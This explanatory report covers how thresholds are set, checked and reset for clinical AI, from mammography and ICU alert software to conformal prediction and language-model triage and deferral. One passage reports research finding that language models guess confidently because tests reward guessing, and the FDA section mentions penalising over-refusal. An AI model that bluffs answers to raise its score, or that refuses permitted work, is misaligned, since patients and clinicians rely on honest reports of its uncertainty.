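Setting a threshold requires a record of who was ill, and hospitals keep that record in different ways. In the Swedish data, with specificity held at 93%, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% if only cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram counted. For the same mammograms and decisions, it was 54% if cancers diagnosed within three years counted. Most of the cancers known in the first year are ones the radiologists found themselves, so they seem to miss very few.

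The three AI systems matched the radiologists when Schurz and colleagues used three years of follow-up. With one year, the systems could match the radiologists' sensitivity only by raising many more false alarms. A hospital that wanted software "as sensitive as our radiologists" would therefore choose a lower threshold if it had only a year of records.

The unit of counting matters too. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes software that estimates, every five minutes, the risk that a heart patient in intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours. Deterioration followed 4.4% of the five-minute periods but occurred in 23.4% of the stays. Both are correct rates for the same patients. If a hospital with identical patients put 23.4% into the prevalence formula as its new rate, the formula would change a correct risk estimate of 10%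 to 42%.

Scores can also depend on how staff keep records. Of the software's 86 inputs, 29 describe only how staff documented and managed the patient, such as how recently they had charted anything and which measurements were missing. A model using only those 29 had an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.815 for all 86. At a hospital where nurses chart more often, an equally sick patient might get a different score. Removing the 29 inputs lowered the AUC by only 0.007, so a maker could leave them out to avoid this problem.

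### A threshold that flagged almost nobody

Boulanger also tested what happens when a hospital inherits a threshold without checking it. The software's settings contained an alert threshold of 0.72, which gave an F1 score of 0.078 (1 is perfect) when applied to the intensive care patients. In one set of 160,748 five-minute periods, only 621 reached the threshold, and the software raised an alert in 13% of the stays in which the patient deteriorated.

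The threshold was too high for an event that followed 4.4% of the periods. Ranking and calibration were not the problem, since the AUC was 0.816 and predicted risks differed from observed frequencies by an average of 0.001. By the cost-ratio formula, a threshold of 0.72 implies that a false alarm is 2.6 times as bad as a missed deterioration, which surely nobody intended. F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.153, where the model flagged 35% of the periods that preceded a deterioration and 28% of its flags were correct.

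The example is a demonstration, though, and does not show a good threshold failing at a new site, because nobody had fitted 0.72 to any group of patients and all the data came from one hospital in Boston.

In a second test, which was closer to a real move to a new site, Boulanger trained the models on earlier admissions and applied them to the most recent three years, when the event rate was 6.0%. The AUC hardly changed, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.019. Refitting the final stage on the new period's outcomes brought the gap back to almost zero but did not improve the ranking.

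Even if the scores stay calibrated, a threshold chosen to maximise F1 needs resetting at each site because the best value depends on how common the event is. Boulanger argues that this is true of thresholds in general, but a threshold derived only from the cost ratio doesn't depend on how common the event is. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a calibrated score is about 0.17 at any hospital that agrees with that ratio.

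Clinicians in Grampian would soon have noticed software that called back half of all women. It is harder to notice that an alert system is broken when it almost never sounds, because staff may assume there are no emergencies.

### When the ranking fails too

Resetting the threshold helps only if the scores still separate the sick from the healthy. Ali, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification*, trained a model to tell malignant from benign spots on digital mammograms. Its AUC was 0.96 on those images but 0.52 on scans of old film mammograms, barely better than guessing, so no threshold would have made it useful on film. This is an extreme case, since few clinics in rich countries still use film, but Epic's widely used sepsis model also ranked patients less accurately in an outside test than its maker had reported.

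Several things often change at once when a threshold moves to a new site. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) developed a model mainly on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, then tested it on smartphone photographs. Ordinary moles made up 70% of the first set and 18% of the second, while the share of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, rose from 5% to 61%.

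The model kept high-confidence cases and deferred the rest. On the original kind of image, it kept 32.4% of cases and got 2.1% of those wrong. On the smartphone photographs, it kept only 11.5% and got 7.0% of those wrong. It deferred more of the unfamiliar images, but not enough to stop the error rate among kept cases from rising.

Shakir and colleagues also compared the two sets after giving each the same mix of diagnoses. The gap in performance narrowed from 19 points to 15 on a measure that weights the four diagnoses equally, so correcting for prevalence would probably have solved only a small part of the problem.

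### What statistical guarantees cover

Conformal prediction's promised error rate depends on new cases coming from the same population as past ones. If 99 past cases and one new case from the same population are ranked by how unusual each looks when paired with its correct answer, the new case is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five most unusual. A method that rejects an answer only when it would put the new case among those five will wrongly reject the correct answer 5% of the time.

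If a model rates a new hospital's images as more unusual, more cases exceed the threshold, and its lists of possible diagnoses miss the right one more often than intended. Shakir and colleagues built lists that should have included the right diagnosis 90% of the time. The lists did so for 90.4% of the original images but only 84.2% of the smartphone photographs. The shortfall was much larger in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), where kidney disease models with the same 90% target included the right answer for only 22% to 25% of patients in a new population. Two of the models gave nearly everyone a single answer that looked confident but was wrong about three quarters of the time.

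*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that a change in the mix of diagnoses can be enough to make a threshold fail, because the basic guarantee is an average across patients. Suppose the lists of possible diagnoses include the correct one for 95% of patients with a common condition and 45% of patients with a rare one. If nine in ten patients have the common condition, the average is 90%. If the new hospital sees equal numbers of both, the average falls to 70%.

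*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which can repair some of this. It weights each past case by how common such cases are at the new site relative to the old one. If people under 50 make up 20% of the old cases and 40% of the new ones, each old case under 50 counts double, and each of the others counts as 0.75. The hospital can estimate these weights without knowing the new patients' diagnoses. The repair works if patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in both places. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version for a changed mix of diagnoses, which requires each disease to present the same way in both places.

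*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that weighting reduces the effective number of past cases, which makes the achieved error rate more variable. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 past cases weighted as in the example count as about 800 unweighted ones. If a group grew from 2% of patients to 50%, they would count as only about 78, because the 20 past cases from that group would have to represent half of the new patients.

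Reweighting the old data cannot make up for cases they lack. For example, Kheiron could not have reweighted images from version 1.7 of the Hologic software to resemble images from version 1.8. Weights based on patients' characteristics also cannot correct for a hospital that defines the disease differently, or treats patients earlier so that fewer deteriorate, because patients with the same characteristics then have a different recorded risk.

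Other methods limit the damage or adjust during use. Statisticians have proved that the loss can't exceed a certain measure of the distance between the old and new scores, but a hospital needs the new scores and the correct answers to calculate that distance. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a method that updates itself as correct answers arrive, using business records that spanned the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The method restored the promised average, but its answers became much less informative. Such methods also need the correct answers quickly. In breast screening, some cancers are found only two or three years after the mammogram, too late for the update to help the women the software has already cleared.

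## How do hospitals check and reset thresholds on local data?

A hospital can learn within weeks whether a threshold flags too many patients, but it may need years to learn how many sick patients the software misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of Google's mammography software that ran into both problems. In a silent trial, the software scores live cases, but the people who decide those cases don't see the results.

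### Google's silent trial in London

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the trial covered 9,266 women at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services. Google intends its software to replace the second of the usual two human readers. When the two readings disagree, a panel decides in a step called *arbitration*.

The research team used mammograms mostly from 2016 to choose a separate threshold for each service, aiming to find as many cancers as possible without creating too much work. After about two weeks, the software's call-back rate was far above the first human reader's at both services, so the team raised both thresholds.

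| | Service 1, first threshold | Service 1, after the reset | Service 2, first threshold | Service 2, after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's call-back rate | 11.3% | 6.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| First reader's call-back rate | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Highest rate within the team's target | 5.8% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 6.7% |

The team consisted of Google employees and researchers from NHS hospitals and universities, and two women from a patient group sat on the steering committee. The team aimed for a call-back rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and for arbitration to be less than 2.5 times as common as with two human readers.

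The limit on arbitration matters because one arbitration reading by a panel takes about as long as five ordinary readings. In the same team's analysis of 115,973 past screenings, replacing the second reader with the software would have cut ordinary readings by 46% but raised arbitration readings by 60%. Total reading time would still have fallen by 32%, but a threshold that flagged many more women could have used up much of that saving.

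Neither target set a minimum number of cancers for the software to find. The team used the call-back rate as a stand-in because it didn't yet know which women would turn out to have cancer.

Service 2 missed the target even after the reset, and the trial ended without another adjustment. In real use, the software would have flagged about 53 more women per 1,000 than the first reader did, and most of those would have gone to arbitration. Service 1 met the target only because its human readers had started calling back more women. Its new rate of 6.7% would have been too high in the first few weeks.

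Kelly and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the eight-year gap between the mammograms they used to set the thresholds and those in the trial. By the time of the trial, human readers were calling back a smaller share of women, especially at service 2, and the services had newer equipment. In the past screenings, the software called back 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. If a service replaced its machines one at a time, its average call-back rate would gradually rise, so it makes sense to count call-backs separately for each type of machine.

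The rates also varied a lot from week to week. Some variation is inevitable with small numbers. In a week with 400 women, software with a true call-back rate of 10% could easily call back anywhere from 7% to 13% of them. A gap as large as the one in London is obvious after two weeks, but a drift from 5% to 6% would take much longer to confirm.

### How many cancers a hospital needs

Data from about 1,800 women are enough to estimate a 5% call-back rate to within one percentage point. Counting missed cancers takes far more data, because so few women have cancer.

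Suppose a hospital wants to show that its software misses fewer than 1% of cancers. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no misses among n cancers would be

0.99ⁿ

If the software missed 1% of cancers, the chance of seeing no misses among n cancers would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% once n reaches 299. A hospital that sees no misses among about 300 cancers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. With 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would have to screen about 37,500 women to find 300 cancers. If the software missed one cancer, the hospital would need 473 cancers, or about 59,000 women, to reach the same conclusion.

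Good software would often fail this test. Software that misses 0.5% of cancers, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of missing none in a sample of 300.

A 1% limit on missed cancers might suit software that clears mammograms nobody else will read. Google's software would not meet that limit, since it flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found in the past data, but a person would also read every mammogram. Checking a looser limit takes far less data. A hospital could show that the software misses fewer than 10% of cancers if it caught all 29 in a sample, which would take data from about 3,600 women.

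The London trial included only 73 cancers. Even if the software had flagged every one, the team could not have ruled out a miss rate of 4%. Running a silent trial for longer reduces this uncertainty only slowly. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), report that South Birmingham's screening service ran Mia, the program tested in Grampian, silently for eight months. In that time, human readers called back 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer.

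These counts also leave out cancers that the human readers missed. British women are screened every three years, so Kelly and colleagues' study of past mammograms followed them for 39 months. The software had flagged a quarter of the interval cancers at the original screening. Raising a threshold to bring the call-back rate closer to that of human readers would probably lose some of these early detections, and a two-month trial can't show how many.

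Hospitals therefore face a trade-off between old mammograms with known outcomes and recent ones that show how the software behaves on current equipment. With a 39-month follow-up, mammograms are more than three years old before their outcomes are known, so some gap is unavoidable, though it need not be eight years. A hospital can check sensitivity on the old mammograms and call-backs on the new ones, but it then has to assume that sensitivity has not fallen on the new machines.

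Checking the software separately for different groups of women takes even more data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which they say would require 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That number of examinations seems too low, because at 8 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000 to find that many cancers.

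### The steps of a local check

Local checking usually starts with the hospital's own past cases. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion study, Google used 10,000 past cases from each of two screening centres to choose a threshold that gave a suitable call-back rate there. Google said it would do the same before any British screening centre started using the software. Ten thousand cases contain about 80 cancers, so this method can set the call-back rate quite precisely but gives a much less precise estimate of sensitivity. The software's maker also still does the calculation, even when the data are local.

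Next, the hospital runs a silent trial, which tests the threshold on current patients and can expose faults that archived cases would not reveal. The Aberdeen study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* found that images from 29% of women never reached the software, because an old computer system ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The software then excluded 10% of the examinations it received. A hospital that had planned its staffing as if the software would read every examination would have had too few readers.

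The hospital then has to choose a threshold, or tell the maker what result it wants if it needs the maker's help or permission to change the setting. It should decide on the acceptable call-back rate and the lowest acceptable sensitivity before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the software achieves.

Anthony Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes that the maker supply the evidence for the sign-off and that the hospital's governance group and clinical safety officer verify it. (This is not the Kelly who led the London study.) The sign-off record should include the threshold, the expected results and their margins of error. Without those figures, nobody can tell a year later whether the software has changed.

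Hospitals can start monitoring with numbers that don't depend on a diagnosis, such as the share of cases the software flags, defers or can't process. Anthony Kelly recommends tracking the abstention rate for this reason. Hospitals can also ask radiologists whether they agree with the software. In Moscow, 33 users sent 8,406 responses about a mammography program and agreed with it 79.2% of the time, according to *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*. A fall in agreement would be a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't show whether the radiologists or the software had been right.

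Checking too often produces false alarms. If 12 sites each checked their call-back rate weekly against limits that chance alone breaches 5% of the time, together they would get about 31 false alarms a year. Limits that chance breaches 0.3% of the time would cut this to about two, but the sites would take longer to detect a real change. Averaging over several weeks is a reasonable compromise.

The hospital also needs to decide in advance what will trigger a new check. Anthony Kelly suggests one every year, plus one whenever the maker updates the model or the mix of patients changes. If performance has changed materially since sign-off, the options include recalibrating the software, retraining it or suspending it. He acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted limit, so each hospital has to set its own. The FDA has not settled what should trigger a reassessment. It asked for public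 comments on the question by December 2025, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

Software updates should be checked even when they look like improvements. AuntMinnieEurope describes a Norwegian comparison of two versions of Transpara on 117,709 past screenings. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% in the newer version. Among 200 interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44.5%, but 23 of these cancers gained a top score and 24 others lost it. A programme that sent only screenings that scored 10 to a second reader would have sent a noticeably different group of women after the update.

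### How many hospitals check

The best figures come from an annual survey of American hospitals and cover predictive AI in general, such as software that estimates which patients may deteriorate. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 responses in *Health Affairs*. According to the University of Minnesota, they found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy locally and 44% had checked them for bias.

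US government researchers later compared the 2023 and 2024 surveys. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring after installation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
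| All | 63% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a health system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

Hospitals in health systems are checking more of their models, while independent hospitals haven't improved. The gap between them grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year. Money and expertise probably explain part of the gap. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built their own models.

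Local validation may be less common than these figures suggest. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited in 2024 responded. The question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because a larger one in the same group had run a test. It also didn't cover whether anyone had checked the threshold. A hospital that had calculated only the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, could truthfully say it had evaluated a model's accuracy.

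In 2024, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating their models. They most often named a special AI committee (66%), followed by department heads (60%). Even if several people need to be involved, someone still has to be responsible for the decision to change a threshold.

### What guidance and registries offer

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose partners include health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to ask makers how they validated a product and whether they would tune or validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. It also advises hospitals to agree in the contract who will monitor the software, and to arrange for the maker to tell them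 about updates that might call for an extra check.

The guidance recommends more frequent checks for software that influences clinical decisions than for software that helps with paperwork. It doesn't specify a sample size, a pass mark or a schedule, so a hospital could follow it and still test its mammography software on too few women to measure how often it misses cancers.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary AI certification in 2026. It covers a hospital's governance and monitoring rather than individual products, as 24x7 notes. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first to earn it. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, told Digital Health Insights (*Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification*, 2026) that the assessor picked one AI tool and asked for everything connected with it, including the contract and the data the hospital had used to evaluate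 it. The assessor also asked staff whether they used the tool. These checks should at least make it harder for a hospital to pass with a policy that nobody follows.

The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares a site's AI results with national benchmarks and with similar facilities. It also records the imaging equipment, protocols and software version, according to the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*. These details could help a hospital tell whether a jump in flags came from a new scanner or from a change in its patients. But a benchmark is only a rough guide to the right threshold, because a hospital with sicker patients should flag more of them.

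In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists keeps a register of AI products and where hospitals use them. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes it as a searchable list with basic details. A hospital could use the register to find others with the same software and ask what threshold they use, but the hospital would have to collect the results itself.

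### Can small hospitals afford it?

*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals buy broadly trained software, validate it on their own data, adjust the threshold if necessary and keep monitoring it after installation. The London trial supports this approach. Google had set the thresholds using each service's own past mammograms, which is more than many hospitals would ask for, but those thresholds still produced two to three times as many call-backs as the human readers.

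The objection to local checks is that small hospitals lack the money and staff for them. CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, lists limited data systems, overstretched compliance teams and little bargaining power with suppliers among the centres' difficulties. The number of products adds to the burden. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals using AI in the 2025 hospital survey applied it to an average of nine of the 16 purposes listed. Nine thorough evaluations a year would be unrealistic for a hospital with one or two IT staff.

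In *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute think tank, Coleman (2026) argues that expensive safeguards could leave rural hospitals unable to use AI that richer hospitals can afford. He mainly criticizes outside certification and consultants' reviews of training data, but the argument also applies to compulsory local validation. He proposes software that compares each patient's image with the images used to develop the product and warns the doctor if they differ too much. The doctor could then choose not to use the AI for that patient or treat its answer with more caution.

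This is only a proposal so far. It might detect images from an unfamiliar machine, and the hospital wouldn't have to collect its own test data. But it wouldn't detect that a disease had become rarer, and the hospital couldn't use it to decide where to put the threshold. Someone would also have to decide how different is too different, which is another threshold to choose and check.

Hospitals can answer some local questions with little data. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deployment-Specific Benefit and Harm in Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, examined a test of whether a correction to software that searches clinical notes would help or harm a hospital's results. The test's specificity was 33% with ten local documents and 97% with 75. Counting flags also takes little effort. A hospital can compare the software's monthly flag rate on each machine with the rate it expected, and it doesn't need a data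 scientist to notice that the rate has doubled. There seems to be little reason to excuse even a small hospital from this check.

Measuring missed disease, however, takes more than money. A hospital that screens 5,000 women a year would need seven and a half years to screen 37,500, and by then it would probably have new machines and software. Twenty such hospitals could reach that number in less than five months by pooling their results, but they would still have to wait for interval cancers to appear. They would also need to use the same software version and group the results by machine.

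Registries are the most promising way to do this. AHRA, an association of medical imaging managers, points out that thousands of American facilities already send data to other American College of Radiology registries, so many could join the College's Assess-AI registry without building a new reporting system. Small hospitals could sensibly count their own flags and rely on pooled data for the miss rate. The pooled rate would be useful only if the hospitals also reported their thresholds.

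## Who sets the threshold when the system is a language model?

Mammography software gives every scan a score, so a hospital can at least ask where the threshold is. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text instead. It may answer a patient's question, ask for more detail or advise the patient to see a doctor, and there is often no number to adjust to change how often it does each.

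Several parties influence that behaviour instead. The model's maker influences it through training, which rewards some kinds of answer over others. A company that builds a medical product on the model writes standing instructions for it, called a *prompt*, such as "if in doubt, tell the patient to seek urgent care". The company can also add fixed rules outside the model, such as sending any message that mentions chest pain to a nurse. A hospital may be able to edit the prompt and the rules, but it normally can't change the training.

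### Where a confidence score can come from

A product can still defer by score if its developers can measure the model's confidence. One way is to use the probability that the model calculates for each token, or small piece of text, as it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, point out that a language model's output probability is the probability of a piece of text, which can differ from the probability of the medical decision the text expresses. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing "heart attack" and a 30% chance of writing "myocardial infarction", which means the same thing. Its probability for the diagnosis is 80%, but software that checked only the first phrase would record 50%. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would defer the case even though the probability of the diagnosis is above the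 threshold.

Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence. When Chatrath and colleagues did this, GPT-5.4 needed much more human review than the equally accurate Sonnet 5. Tang and Chen cite several studies that found stated confidence and token probabilities to be weak indicators of whether a medical model is right. They attribute this partly to the later stages of training, which make models more accurate but also inflate their confidence. A maker that retrains its model could therefore change what a score of 0.9 means without telling the hospitals that rely on it.

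A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten answers are the same, the confidence is 0.9. This takes more computation, because the model has to run ten times, and it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

Tang and Chen propose listing the possible answers and training the model to give a probability for each. They compared this with a version of the same model trained to write its answers, on four kinds of task with up to 200 test cases each. The probabilities from the first version matched observed accuracy much better, with up to ten times less calibration error. Accuracy was similar, except that the first version was worse at counting blood cells. It had also received more detailed feedback in training, so the output format may not explain the whole improvement. The method needs a list of possible answers,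 which an open conversation with a patient doesn't have.

### A penalty for wrong answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, suggested another way to set a threshold. They argue that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

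They propose that a test's instructions state a confidence level, t, above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

A model gains points on average by answering only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 9 points at t = 0.9 and 99 points at t = 0.99. At t = 0.9, a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should say "I don't know". With a 95% chance, it would gain half a point on average.

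This is Chow's rule in another form. At t = 0.9, "I don't know" scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 10 points less. That makes an error ten times as bad as a deferral, so deferring is better when the chance of an error is above 10%.

In a test, whoever writes the instructions chooses the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect the harm it does, but that this harm depends on the question, the application and the users. A developer can't know all of these when it trains a general-purpose model. It could, however, train the model to follow any t given in the prompt, and a hospital could then set its own.

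That would give hospitals an adjustable setting, provided the model can accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be right. A hospital could check this by running the model on its own past cases at t = 0.9. If fewer than 90% of the answers were right, the model would not be following the instruction.

A single value of t also treats all wrong answers alike. Telling a patient with a heart attack to rest is much worse than sending a patient with heartburn to an emergency department. A medical version would need a separate penalty for each kind of error, as in the cost-ratio formula.

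### Finding emergencies in patients' messages

The most detailed recent evidence on medical deferral comes from *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each message and judged whether it described a hazard, such as an overdose or a heart problem. They found hazards in 165 messages (8.2%).

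The researchers tested 13 systems, including language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For triage without a physician, they required a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80%, a standard they based on the trial of IDx-DR, the software for diabetic eye disease. None of the systems met that standard, and neither did any of 217 voting schemes or 156 two-stage combinations. The most balanced voting scheme had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 57.5%.

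Even 80% sensitivity might be too low for this task, because a patient whose overdose is missed may die before anyone corrects the error. Diabetic eye disease missed at one screening can still be found at a later one.

The three language models had the same prompt, with instructions to put patient safety first and err towards escalation. The results below are for the models without example messages.

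| Model | Messages flagged, of 2,000 | Hazards found, of 165 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 286 | 49 | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 305 | 53 | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 3 | 1.8% | 99.5% |

GPT-5.5 flagged 23 times as many messages as Gemini under identical instructions. Whoever writes "err towards escalation" therefore has only limited control over the threshold, because each model responds to the phrase differently. The researchers couldn't correct this by moving a cut-off, since the models returned only yes or no. Newer models may do better, but a hospital that switched models and kept its prompt could still get a very different number of flags.

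Giving Claude similar messages with the correct labels as examples in the prompt also changed its sensitivity. Sensitivity rose from 81.5% to 100% on 41 messages that physicians wrote for testing, but fell from 29.7% to 21.8% on messages from real patients. The patients wrote more simply and far more colloquially than the physicians. A developer who tested only on the physicians' messages would have thought the examples made the product safer.

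Basu and colleagues also looked for systems that could find at least 80% of hazards if clinicians reviewed every flagged message. The best ones were older and simpler than language models. For each level of sensitivity, the table shows the system that sent clinicians the fewest harmless messages.

| Minimum sensitivity | Messages sent to clinicians, per 1,000 | Hazards missed, per 1,000 messages |
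|---|---|---|
| 80% | 654 | 16.5 |
| 85% | 729 | 12 |
| 90% | 817 | 8 |
| 95% | 906 | 4 |

The system in the second row, a statistical model based on the words in each message, had a sensitivity of 85.5% and left clinicians almost three quarters of the messages to read. If they had read the same number at random, they would have found about 73% of the hazards, so the software helped only a little. Of the 542 messages that nobody would have read, 24 described a hazard. Performance on new messages would probably be slightly worse, because the researchers chose these thresholds using the results from the same 2,000 messages.

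A clinic that moves from the second row to the third reads 88 more messages per 1,000 and finds four more hazards, or one for every 22 extra messages. At a minute per message, 22 minutes seems a short time to spend finding a possible emergency. Reading the 94 messages still unread at the fourth row would also find about four hazards, so a clinic that considers 22 messages per hazard worthwhile has little reason to leave any message unread. It might do better to use the scores to decide which messages to read first.

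The health network's own system shows how much can depend on the threshold. Its developers trained it to treat a missed hazard as 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the cost-ratio formula, it should therefore flag any message with a risk above about 4%, which is below the average risk of 8%. Software that is poor at telling hazardous messages from safe ones will then flag nearly everything, and one version flagged 1,828 of the 2,000 messages. Another version, using a threshold the team had tuned for high sensitivity on other messages, flagged ten and found four hazards. Basu and colleagues attribute the difference to the thresholds because both versions ranked messages about equally well.

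### Prescribing for epilepsy in Uganda

Agreement between answers gave better results in a study of children with epilepsy. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model to suggest drugs at clinics with few specialists and refer uncertain cases. They used notes from two groups of patients at Ugandan referral centres. Neurologists who reviewed an unadapted model's reasoning found that many of its mistakes reflected Western prescribing habits. Such a model would probably give the same Western answer if asked the same question ten times, with high agreement.

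The researchers therefore had the model learn from local prescriptions. It suggested drugs for 50 patients, compared its suggestions with what the physicians had prescribed, and turned recurring mistakes into new instructions for itself. The researchers kept the five resulting prompts that did best on other patients.

For a new patient, each of the five prompts produces three ranked suggestions. A first choice counts for 0.85, a second for 0.11 and a third for 0.04, and a treatment's confidence score is the weighted average of these values across the prompts. With equal weights, a treatment ranked first under all five prompts scores 0.85, and one ranked first under three and second under two scores about 0.55.

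Across all cases, the top suggestion matched the physician's prescription 70% of the time in one group of patients and 75% in the other. Rajesh and colleagues report 95% precision when the system handles only the half of cases with the highest confidence, and 99% when it handles only the top quarter.

These scores can't serve as the p in the t/(1 − t) rule. They normally can't exceed 0.85, so a clinic that set t at 0.9 would refer nearly every patient, including the quarter for whom the system was almost always right. The clinic would have to choose a threshold from local results or refer as many patients as its specialists could see.

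The figures also measure agreement with physicians, whose choices aren't always the best treatment. The physicians in the study worked at centres with specialist neurologists. Patients at ordinary clinics, where the system would be most useful, may differ from the patients it was trained on.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA has begun to consider how to test products like these. In August 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The paper doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

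The paper sorts a product's functions along two axes. The first is how independently the product acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. A score for future heart risk gives information, while a strongly worded recommendation to go to an emergency department directs action. The second axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower on this axis than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

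A product can move along the first axis during a conversation, starting with general information and ending with firm advice. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is also considering whether to treat products for patients as riskier than those for clinicians, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer.

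The FDA proposes ten groups of tests, from which a maker would use those relevant to its product. Two of them concern deferral directly, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One tests whether the product recognises danger and escalates in time. It counts both missed and unnecessary escalations as errors, so a product that sent everybody to the emergency department would do badly. The other, "Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral", treats false confidence about disputed or outdated information as a safety failure. A third group, on staying within the product's intended purpose, also penalises refusing too often.

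These tests would apply to the finished product, including its prompt and fixed rules. This makes sense because, in the Medicaid results, the same prompt had very different effects on different models. A company could not rely on another product's results just because both used GPT-5.5.

The maker would specify the pass marks in advance, so the important judgment would be how many missed emergencies to accept for each needless referral. The FDA hasn't said what it would accept. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much testing each part of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing classes of medical device.

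After the tests, a maker would confirm that the product works in practice, perhaps by running a silent trial or having clinicians judge its answers in real cases. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the FDA also asks whether to compare a product with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a delayed appointment or none. That comparison could justify a lower threshold for acting where doctors are scarce, but it could also lead to a lower standard of care for poorer patients, such as those in the Medicaid study.

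#### More uncertainty before approval, more checks afterwards

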